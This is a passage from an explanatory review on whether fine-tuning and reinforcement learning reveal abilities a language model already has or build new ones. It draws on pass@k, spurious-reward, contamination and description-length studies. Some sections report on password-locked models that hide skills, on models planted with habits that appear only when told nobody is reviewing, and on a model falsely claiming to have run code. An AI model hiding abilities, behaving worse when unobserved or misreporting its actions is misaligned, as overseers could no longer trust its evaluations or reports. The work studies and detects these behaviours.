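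That model provides the missing comparison for facts, and it shows that absent knowledge can look like recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the questions. In a hypothetical case where the right option tended to be the longest, a model could learn to pick the longest option and then do better on questions about authors it was never trained on. The set also has ten questions for each author, so the answer to one may help with another unless an examiner keeps all ten in either training or testing. The researchers also found that recovery depended on the answer format. Models that had unlearned the hazardous biology recovered well when they had to choose a letter, but not always when they were scored on the text of the answer.

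*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a related effect, in which fine-tuning on questions about other people or things, phrased in the same way, tends to bring back answers that a model had unlearned. It describes the ideal comparison as a model retrained without the material, which should not gain from the same fine-tuning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation. When training on unrelated items brought back erased ones, the weights moved almost directly back along the path the erasure had taken. This resembles the password-locked models, in which undoing a single change restored many skills at once.

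Deeb and Roger also paired randomly generated names with randomly generated years of birth, so that the facts could not contain any accidental pattern. No model could have known these facts, so the researchers had to teach them by fine-tuning. This made the test less realistic, since their results suggest that knowledge added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from a model's main training.

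### Why the argument fails for skills that follow a rule

Success on an untrained question is strong evidence that the model already had the answer when the question is about an arbitrary fact, but not when it tests a skill that follows a rule. Someone who studies 400 worked additions can then add two numbers she has never seen together, because the examples show the method. Gelman's untrained questions about liquid had this weakness, since a rule about rearranging chips also applies to pouring water.

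Deeb and Roger ran into the same problem with a standard set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Some questions tested skills and others relied on the same pieces of information, so practice on part of the set could have taught a model to answer the rest. They filtered the set before using it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi see another difficulty in extending their method to reasoning, because a skill has no single moment when it becomes correct.

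Many skills include some arbitrary facts, however, and an examiner can score those separately. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model on French recipes and its translations of repair manuals improve. The recipes could have taught it better grammar, because the same rules apply to both kinds of text. But if the model now translates *tournevis* as "screwdriver", it must have learned the word before the fine-tuning, because no recipe would have taught it.

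For skills made up entirely of rules, an examiner can invent rules that are unrelated to one another. Greenblatt and colleagues' toy task would be a good place to start. The examiner could train the model on eight of the 16 hidden functions and test it on the other eight. If the functions were unrelated, demonstrations of the first eight could not teach the second eight. To check this, the examiner could give the same training to a model that had never learned any of the 16, which should improve only on the eight functions it was trained on.

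## Reinforcement learning in mathematics: new reasoning or old reasoning made reliable

Mathematics consists almost entirely of rules, so a model that gets better at unseen problems after extra training may have learned the rules during that training or known them already. Since 2025, researchers have debated which of these happens in reinforcement learning, the method used to train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

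### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can train a model on mathematics problems without worked solutions, because a program can check the answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The training then makes the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

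Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, subtracts the group's average reward (0.25) from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.43). Each right answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its score. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the kind of problem it most needs to learn.

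The method therefore strengthens answers the model already gives sometimes, which is a good reason to suspect that it reveals abilities. But Gelman's five-year-olds also heard only whether their answers were right, and psychologists still disagreed about whether the feedback had taught them a rule.

### Giving the untrained model many tries

Researchers can find out what a model could do before training by letting it try each problem many times. In best-of-many sampling, they collect, say, 64 answers to each problem and count it as solved if at least one is right. They write the resulting score as pass@64.

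Suppose a model gets a certain problem right 5% of the time. The chance that it fails all 64 tries is 0.95 to the power of 64, or about 4%, so it has about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises its success rate to 90%, its score with one try per problem will rise sharply, while its 64-try score will barely change. A gain that appears with one try and vanishes with many suggests that training made the model more reliable at something it could already do. The 64-try score doesn't measure usefulness, because in practice someone has to know which of the 64 answers is right.

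In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in this way. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba with seven billion weights, on 2,000 problems from a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, then tested it on those problems and 821 others from the same collection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

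| Training steps | Practised problems, one try | New problems, one try | New problems, at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 training steps, the model improved about as much on new problems as on practised ones. A teacher would take that as a sign of real learning, but the untrained model could already solve 69% of the new problems given enough tries, and training did not raise that figure. After step 150, the model gained another 16 points on the practised problems and only 3 on the new ones, so most of the later gain was specific to the practice set.

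Meanwhile, the share of new problems that the model could solve in 256 tries fell. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so the model is less likely to find a rare solution. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers more random to compensate, but this closed only part of the gap.

The pattern was similar with five other versions of reinforcement learning, with other models, and on programming and picture-based problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 after, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce and does not give them new ones.

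Best-of-many sampling can detect abilities that training adds. Yue and colleagues also examined a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by its stronger model R1. The fine-tuned model beat the original no matter how many tries both had.

Lucky guesses might inflate the untrained model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random, given a thousand tries at each problem, would get about 63% of them right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest AIME problems each model had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the untrained model's six problems and four of the trained model's six.

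These numbers are small, and another study gives more reason to worry. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a trained model reached far fewer right answers by sound reasoning than its ordinary scores suggested, and that the number of soundly reasoned answers levelled off at about 64 tries. This is less of a worry for Yue and colleagues' programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

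One success in 256 tries is also a generous definition of ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the untrained model gets each step right 60% of the time. It gets all ten right in about 0.6% of its tries, so it has a 79% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256. If training raises its accuracy to 95% on each step, it will solve the problem 60% of the time. By the 256-try measure, the model could probably already solve the problem before training, but a teacher whose pupil had improved this much would say that the pupil had learned to do the steps.

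### Random rewards, a single problem and 29 solutions

If reinforcement learning mainly gets a model to use abilities it already has, the rewards may not need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems.

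| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing; a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no mathematical information, so the 21-point gain must have come from something the model already had. Whatever it was seems to have been unusual, because Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse.

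Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it has no way to run. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers and got 61% of those right, compared with 28% of the others. After training, even with uninformative rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers.

If nothing else had changed, going from 65% to 90% would have added about eight points to the score, and going to 100% would have added less than twelve. So the habit could explain at most about half of the gain from random rewards.

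Random rewards strengthen some of a model's habits even though they push each answer up about as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on how far one round of training can move a word's probability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through an example with a limit of 20%. Under random rewards, the limit's net effect is to pull a word's probability back up if it has fallen by more than 20% and back down if it has risen by more than 20%. A word that the model chooses 85% of the time can fall that far, but it cannot rise that far, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. The net effect can therefore only pull that word's probability up, which makes the model's most likely choices even more likely.

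Training on a single problem can also be enough to raise a model's score. Shao and colleagues tried Yiping Wang and colleagues' 2025 training method, in which the model practises one problem repeatedly with correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26 points on MATH-500. Like the password-locked models that recovered after one demonstration, it must already have had most of the mathematical methods. The training often failed on other families of models, as random rewards did.

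*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar result from fine-tuning Qwen models of three sizes on only 29 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The model with 32 billion weights became much better at reasoning problems, while those with 1.5 billion and 7 billion gained little or got worse. The smaller models still got better at predicting the text of such solutions, so they learned something about how the solutions are written.

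The researchers suggest that the ability to reason was partly latent in the large model. The comparison with smaller models shows that the 29 solutions do not teach reasoning to just any model. But a large model may also learn more from each example, as a quick child learns more from two hints. The researchers ruled out one simpler explanation, that a larger model gains more because fine-tuning has more numbers to adjust. The 32-billion-weight model still improved substantially when they trained only 0.03% as many numbers.

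### Problems the model had already read

The conclusions from these results depend on the test problems being new to the model. Wu and colleagues checked this by giving models the first part of each problem and letting them continue. One problem in MATH-500 begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly filled in the rest, 2^24 a perfect *n*th power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

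The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (problems published in 2021) | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's main training data evidently included many of these problems, and probably their solutions.

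Because of contamination, the gains from random rewards may have come from the model giving remembered answers more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Contamination also affects Yue and colleagues' work, since a model that remembers an answer will probably produce it at least once in 256 tries, even before reinforcement learning. One of their three sets of programming problems is less exposed because it dates from August 2024 to January 2025.

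Wu and colleagues found that the starting score was misleading too. The tests wrapped each problem in a chat format unfamiliar to the untrained Qwen model, which did much better without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the level it had already reached without the format.

Problems published after a model's training give a cleaner test. On the 2024 AIME, Shao and colleagues' model gained 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates all the models they used, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The exam has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is between one and two problems.

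Wu and colleagues generated their own problems, long chains of arithmetic with random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers were often long decimals, the researchers gave partial rewards for close answers. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. After training with correct rewards, the model scored higher than the best of its 16 tries had before training.

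This is a sign of a new ability by the logic of best-of-many sampling, though 16 is a small number of tries. Wu and colleagues think the model carried over its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the success of random rewards.

But contamination can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got large gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They used OLMo-2, a model with seven billion weights whose developers have published copies saved at many points in its training.

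Early in the main training, reinforcement learning did almost nothing for the model, even with correct rewards. At the end of the main training, correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points from a starting score of 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. The developers then trained the model further on a richer mixture of texts. Soon after this phase began, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points from a starting score of 13.5%.

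This gain is less dependable than the average suggests. Four of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across the twelve copies saved during the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 12 points to the gain of 27, and it exceeded 10 points in only three of them.

Mao and colleagues also report the best of many runs, which exaggerates what random rewards can do, because choosing the best run requires knowing the right answers. The average gains don't have this problem. The researchers prove that coin-toss rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model can't have learned the answers from them.

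If random rewards improve a model, that is therefore good evidence that the training revealed an ability the model already had. Correct rewards may also build new abilities. At the end of OLMo-2's main training, correct rewards did far better than random ones. They may have taught the model to solve the problems, or made it more likely to produce correct solutions it already found occasionally, which random rewards could favour only by luck.

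Researchers still disagree about why random rewards sometimes work. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that GRPO's limit is responsible and argues that random rewards harm strong models less because most of the answers rewarded by chance are right. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. The more advanced version still gained more, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) calls the question open because the studies use different prompts, models and GRPO settings.

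### Problems that the untrained model could not solve

The best evidence that reinforcement learning builds abilities would be success on problems that the untrained model fails however often it tries. But ordinary reinforcement learning can't learn from such problems directly, because every attempt scores zero. Researchers have found several ways around this.

Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of invented functions that rearrange or alter strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems in which the model had to apply two functions in turn without seeing their definitions. The model learned to combine functions in pairs it had not practised and improved on longer chains than any in its training. Since the functions were invented, the model can't have read the problems beforehand.

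A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose an untrained model can apply each function but correctly hands the result of one to the next only 5% of the time. On problems with one handover, a group of eight answers has about a one-in-three chance of including a success to reward. The model would solve a problem with three handovers only about once in 8,000 tries, so it would probably fail even with 256 tries. If practice on the short problems raises the success rate of each handover to 90%, the model will solve the long ones 73% of the time. The training would have strengthened only what the model could already do occasionally, yet the model could now solve problems that had been practically out of reach.

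Sun and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose families of programming problems that the untrained model almost never solved. They gave partial credit at first, so that the model could learn before it was able to write a complete solution. Its success rate stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. Afterwards it did well on new problems from the practised families (near transfer) and on some problems that combined practised skills, but it remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution (far transfer).

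Liu and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. It solved more problems than the untrained model even when both had many tries, especially on the kinds of problem the untrained model had been worst at. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained for longer, but they used only 2,000 problems, all in mathematics, so the greater variety in *ProRL* may explain the different results.

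Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a few solutions from a stronger model. They gave each model 256 tries at every training problem and picked 20 problems that it rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on the stronger model's solutions to those 20, then used ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems, and repeated the cycle three times.

They tested five models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

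The gain probably comes from a small number of problems. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models, already solved 96% of MATH-500 before reinforcement learning when given 256 tries at each problem. If the other models were as close to the maximum, most of the gain must have come from the AIME, where the models would have solved about four more of the 30 problems in each year.

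The result also shows that two reasonable tests can disagree. The models solved problems that they had failed in 256 tries, so by Yue and colleagues' measure the training built an ability. But the training used only about 60 solutions from the stronger model. By the reasoning of the 29-solution study, or of *Excess Description Length*, which measures the information that training supplies, so little teaching suggests that most of the ability was already there.

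All of these experiments used fairly small models that anyone can download. Shao and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning triggers latent abilities, but they limit this claim to training on the scale of such open projects. Companies can train their strongest models for much longer and let them use tools while they practise, so the balance between revealing abilities and building them may be different in those models.

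### Reachable within a stated budget

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a definition that would make such disagreements easier to state. A model's *accessible support* is the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a limited budget, such as a fixed number of tries. Li and Liu call a gain from training elicitation if it makes behaviours already in that set more likely, and creation if it adds behaviours to the set. These correspond respectively to revealing an ability and building one.

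The analysis starts from a formula for reinforcement learning that keeps the trained model close to the original. An answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(R/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. R is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour.

Suppose the right answer to a problem has a probability of 1%, the most common wrong answer has 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the right answer's probability by about 7 relative to the wrong answer's, and the right answer is still much less likely. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 148, and the right answer becomes about three times as likely as the wrong one. The score on this problem would rise sharply, although the model could already give the right answer before training. An answer that had zero probability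 before training stays at zero whatever its reward.

Li and Liu distinguish four situations, or regimes.

| Regime | Before training | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model already behaves as wanted fairly reliably | Examples or rewards, with similar results |
| Tail reweighting | The model succeeds rarely, but does so in many tries | Rewards, or fine-tuning on its own successes |
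| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success needs a long series of unlikely steps | Search, credit for intermediate steps, or tools |
| Unsupported | The model never produces the behaviour | New information or a different model |

Most of Yue and colleagues' results fit tail reweighting. Sun and colleagues' partial credit is a way of crossing a barrier, as is practice on short chains of functions before long ones. On this view, the choice between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning doesn't settle whether training created an ability, since fine-tuning can create one if the examples come from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more frequent. Li and Liu add that a fair comparison of the two methods would fine-tune the model on answers that a checker had selected, because otherwise only reinforcement learning benefits from the checker.

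Whether a gain counts as creation or elicitation depends on how many tries the untrained model is allowed. Suppose it solves a problem once in a thousand tries. It then has a 6% chance of solving the problem within 64 tries and a 98% chance within 4,096. If training makes the model solve it every time, the gain counts as creation if the limit is 64 tries and as elicitation if it is 4,096. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of tries, even random strings of words would eventually include the solution, so the limit has to be a number that somebody could realistically run. Li and Liu accept that the classification depends on the limit, and ask researchers to state their evidence for creation instead of pointing to a higher score.

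If the budget counts only tries, Li and Liu's definition can misclassify gains in password-locked models. A locked model might fail a problem in all 64 tries and solve it after one demonstration. The definition would then class the gain as creation, although the researchers had hidden the skill in the model themselves. Li and Liu also mention limits on search and training as part of the budget, and allowing one demonstration would correctly class the gain as elicitation. But a slightly larger allowance would also class Cai and colleagues' gains as elicitation. Li and Liu's paper has no experiments, so it offers no evidence about how much training the budget should allow.

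Mao and colleagues define a model's *reachability* as the highest average score that a stated kind of training can bring it to within a stated number of steps. Two copies of OLMo-2 each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

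## Measuring how much information the training supplied

A training budget needs a unit of measurement. The studies so far have counted demonstrations, solutions or training steps, but none of these has a fixed size. For example, a demonstration for one of Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models could be a whole program or a single letter.

Some researchers have tried to measure how many bits of information training supplies. If training supplies only a few bits but the model ends up with a broad skill, the rest of the skill must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the model's earlier training.

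### The loss on a single answer

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding out which of four equally likely options is right takes two such questions, so it provides 2 bits. If a model gives the right answer probability *p*, learning that answer provides −log₂(*p*) bits.

| Probability the model gave to the right answer | Loss in bits |
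|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 87% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 1% | 6.6 |

A model's cross-entropy loss on an answer is the negative log of the probability it assigns to that answer. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training examples, so engineers already record this loss during training.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the losses to measure what a model has absorbed. They imagine that Alice and Bob have the same model and the same set of questions, but only Alice has the right answers, or labels. She sends Bob the labels one at a time, in a code that gives short messages to answers the model gives a high probability, so each label takes about as many bits as the model's loss on it. After each label, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same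 way. The copies stay identical, and later labels take fewer bits.

Alice's total is the sum of the losses on the labels, each measured before the model trains on that label. Even with the finished model, each new label would still take a few bits to encode, because the model can't predict every answer with certainty. Excess description length is Alice's total minus the product of the number of labels and the finished model's average loss on new examples.

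Suppose two models each start with a loss of 2 bits per label, the same as guessing at random among four options, and both finish at 0.2. The fast model trains on eight examples, and its loss drops to 0.2 after the first. The slow model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, so it averages 1.1.

| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the training labels | 2 + (7 × 0.2) = 3.4 | 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 |
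| Number of labels times final loss | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 |
| Excess description length | 1.8 bits | 900 bits |

The two models would get the same scores on tests before and after training. But their bit counts differ by a factor of 500, which makes the fast model a much better candidate for having had the ability before training.

The count says little without the improvement beside it. A model that learns nothing also absorbs zero bits.

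### Random labels, a choice of rule and a new format

Donoway and colleagues use several artificial cases to show what the measure detects. In one, every label is a random choice from, say, four options. Each of eight training labels then takes 2 bits to encode, and so does each new one, so the count is 16 − 16 = 0, however long the model trains. Memorising the training labels doesn't help the model predict new ones, and it can make the model overconfident. If its loss on new examples rises to 3 bits each, the count is 16 − 24 = −8, which means training has made the model's predictions worse.

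This case assumes that the model already knows the four options. A model that expected to write a sentence would learn from random labels that the answers are A, B, C or D, so its count would be positive. Min and colleagues' randomly labelled examples seem to have helped models in a similar way.

One example can be enough for a model to learn which rule to use. Suppose a model must work out what an unfamiliar symbol means in "3 ⋆ 5". It can add, multiply, average, subtract in either order, pick the larger or smaller number, or write the digits side by side. These give eight different answers, and the model assigns them equal probability. It then trains on one example, with the answer 15. Encoding that label takes 3 bits. If the model now multiplies every time without mistakes, its loss on new problems is zero, so the excess description length is 3 bits.

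Three bits are enough to choose among eight rules but far too few to teach any of them. Donoway and colleagues think fine-tuning can reveal a skill in the same way, by showing the model which of its existing abilities to apply. For a model that can't multiply, the product of two three-digit numbers could be almost any number up to a million, so a single answer could take about 20 bits to specify.

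They also claim that a label with two possible values can carry many bits about the rule on average if there are many rules. That is a mistake, because such a label can't carry more than one bit on average. If one of eight rules predicts "yes" and the other seven predict "no", a "yes" carries 3 bits and a "no" carries 0.2, for an average of about half a bit. The mistake doesn't affect the measure, which adds up actual losses. But a yes-or-no example can single out one rule among many only if its answer was surprising.

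A third artificial case concerns format. Suppose the training examples all begin "The answer is", but the model would have written only the number. Its loss on those words is high in the first example and almost zero after that. An examiner may see this sudden improvement from one example and conclude that the model already had the skill, when it has learned only how to word its answers. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

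### Skills made of many pieces

Some skills consist of many pieces that the model has to learn one by one. Suppose a model takes a quiz on 20 unfamiliar words. Each question asks for the meaning of one word, chosen at random, and gives four options. The model's loss is 2 bits on a word it hasn't trained on and zero on a word it has. The table compares the bits this model absorbs per training example with the figure for the fast model above, which needed one example.

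| Training examples | Twenty separate words | One example is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 35 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

With five examples, the model has learned only four or five of the 20 words, so what it learned seldom helps on the next question. With 35, it has learned most of them. By 200, it has learned them all, and the extra examples teach it nothing new.

Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing the two kinds of training by how the number of bits absorbed per example changes. This number should fall from the start if the model is using an ability it already had, and rise before falling if it is learning something new.

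### Experiments with and without prior knowledge

*Bits That Count* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied the measure to language models of several families and sizes, on tasks ranging from arithmetic and reading comprehension to reasoning in several steps. When a model already had the ability, training needed orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of the best performance the model could reach.

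This would be circular if the researchers had identified existing abilities by how little training they needed. Controlled experiments avoid the problem by first teaching the model the relevant knowledge. Donoway and colleagues summarise one in which researchers taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in the usual notation, and then trained it on a related task. The earlier training reduced the information the task needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. It also changed the curve from the shape expected of new learning to the shape expected of an existing ability. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels as a check, the measured information fell almost to zero.

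The prior lesson was the only planned difference, so the experiment is strong evidence that prior knowledge lowers the count. It also supplies much of the comparison that the password-locked models lacked, because the researchers know which models had the skill. It is less certain that a low count indicates prior knowledge, because other factors may also lower it, such as a larger model or long practice at similar tasks.

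The summary lists models with between one and 14 billion weights, which are small by the standards of 2026.

### How much room the new information takes

Engineers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra numbers, while keeping the original weights unchanged. An adapter that is too small for what the model has to absorb does worse than training all the weights. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable number for existing abilities, and at more than 1 bit for new ones.

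The limit for new abilities makes sense as a limit on storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. An adapter that has to hold more than 1 bit per weight may be filling up.

Storage can't explain the other limit, because at 0.01 to 0.1 bits an adapter would be only 0.5% to 5% full. An adapter may need a minimum number of parameters to influence a model at all, however little it has to store. Donoway and colleagues treat the reason as an open question. Until it is answered, the threshold is a pattern observed in the models they tested, and an examiner can't assume it holds for much larger ones.

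### Training only a few of the weights

Researchers can also limit what training supplies by letting it change only a few of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained only a random selection of parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between the model before fine-tuning and the same model after full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands. The share closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across tasks, model sizes and model families.

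A parameter stored in 32 bits can't hold more than 32 bits of information, so 100 of them hold at most 3,200 bits, the size of 400 characters of plain text. Nobody could write instructions that short for a wide range of mathematics or reading if the reader knew neither. The researchers also chose the parameters at random, so the choice can't have carried any information about the task. This is good evidence that the model already had most of what it used.

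It is less clear what the recovered half consists of. Suppose a model scores 30% before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards, and half of the 40-point gap comes from answers in the wrong format. Training a few parameters could close that half by correcting the format, without bringing out any reasoning. The rest of the gap may include abilities that full fine-tuning built, which would explain why it takes so many more parameters to close. The study offers the number of parameters only as a possible way to distinguish revealed abilities from built ones.

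A network with no earlier training gives a rough comparison. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks by adjusting a small set of parameters, each of which shifts many weights at once in random proportions, and looked for the number of parameters at which training starts to work. A tiny pretrained language model learning to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones needed about 1,800 to 2,600 parameters, or 0.43% to 0.62% of the 413,314 weights they controlled. Small networks trained from scratch needed 14% to 32%. But the networks also differed in their data, design and standard of success, so the researchers caution against attributing the difference to earlier training alone.

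### A test with comparison models

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested whether limited training can expose what a model is hiding. They looked for bad habits, whereas the earlier studies had looked for abilities. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to make five models, each with one bad habit, such as agreeing with faulty arguments or leaving out obvious dangers. Each model showed its habit only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Each was paired with a comparison model that went through similar training but always behaved well.

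The researchers tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal a hidden habit, and none distinguished the models that had it from those that didn't. They then fine-tuned all ten models on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, allowing only 5% of the trainable parameters to change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit picked up the behaviour more strongly than its partner.

The result depends on how many weights the training may change. Neither model in a pair learned anything when training could change too few, and both learned the behaviour when it could change too many, so an examiner who trained all the weights would have concluded that the two models were alike. The difference between the models was greatest at 3% to 10% of the weights for most behaviours, but at 10% to 50% for laziness.

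The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Neil Chowdhury and colleagues had searched for prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, behave strangely. They found some that made it claim to have run code it had no way of running, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the trainable parameters on each behaviour, the false claims about code reached 64% of their level when all the parameters were trained. The other two behaviours reached 0%.

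An examiner can use this method only for behaviours she already suspects, because she has to collect examples of them first. Kane and colleagues also did not establish how often the test gives a false alarm or misses a habit.

One of their comparisons also complicates the use of training as a measure of ability. Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. Adjusting 5% of the trainable numbers taught it to do so in reply to a single message, but teaching it equally well to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%. Such a short course of fine-tuning can't teach a model Greek, so Gemma must have already known the language and needed the extra training to change a habit. A large amount of help therefore doesn't show that the ability was absent, since some of the help may have gone into overcoming the model's usual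 way of responding.

### The count depends on how the training proceeds

The same examples can give different counts under different training procedures. The fast model absorbed 1.8 bits from eight examples. If the engineers used a more cautious setting, each example would change the weights less, and the loss might stay at 2 bits until the model had trained on four examples. The count would then be 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 bits. If they showed the model all eight examples before changing any weights, as engineers often do, the loss would be the full 2 bits on every label, and the count would be 8 × 1.8 = 14.4 bits. In all three cases, the model started with the same knowledge and ended with the same loss.

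Donoway and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend keeping the training procedure fixed when comparing counts. That works for comparing two models on one task. For a claim about a single model, an examiner could try several procedures and report the lowest count that reaches the same final loss. A count from only a few examples also depends on which examples were used, so Donoway and colleagues advise reporting a margin of error.

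Hint counts have a similar weakness, because the score depends on how the examiner has written and ordered the hints. A vague reminder and a nearly complete solution also count as one hint each, whereas a count in bits gives more weight to an answer the model did not expect. The larger advantage of testing a model is that an engineer can return it to its original state and start again with one example, then eight, then a thousand, which is impossible with a child who has already had the lesson.

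The measure also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which supplies information in a different form. A verdict of right or wrong on one answer carries at most 1 bit on average. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong" and therefore predictable. This may partly explain why models learn so little through ordinary reinforcement learning from problems they can hardly ever solve. But a long run checks a great many answers, so the total is not necessarily small.

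### New examples of the same kind

Excess description length uses new examples of the same kind as the training examples, so by itself it measures near transfer at most. If engineers train a model on fifty algebra problems, excess description length measures how much the model absorbed about algebra, but not whether the model also improved at geometry. The argument that the rest of a wide skill must have come from somewhere other than the training therefore needs both a low value on the practised kind of problem and a large gain on other kinds.

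A gain on unusual problems may also have little effect on the average. A rule that saves 1 bit on each of 5% of problems lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits. An evaluator concerned about one dangerous use of a model would have to test that use separately.

The measure doesn't show how a model reaches its answers, either. A trick such as picking the longest option would count as useful information, because it also works on new questions where the longest option tends to be correct. Testing the model on a different kind of problem, where the trick doesn't work, would expose it.

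### Fast learners and partial knowledge

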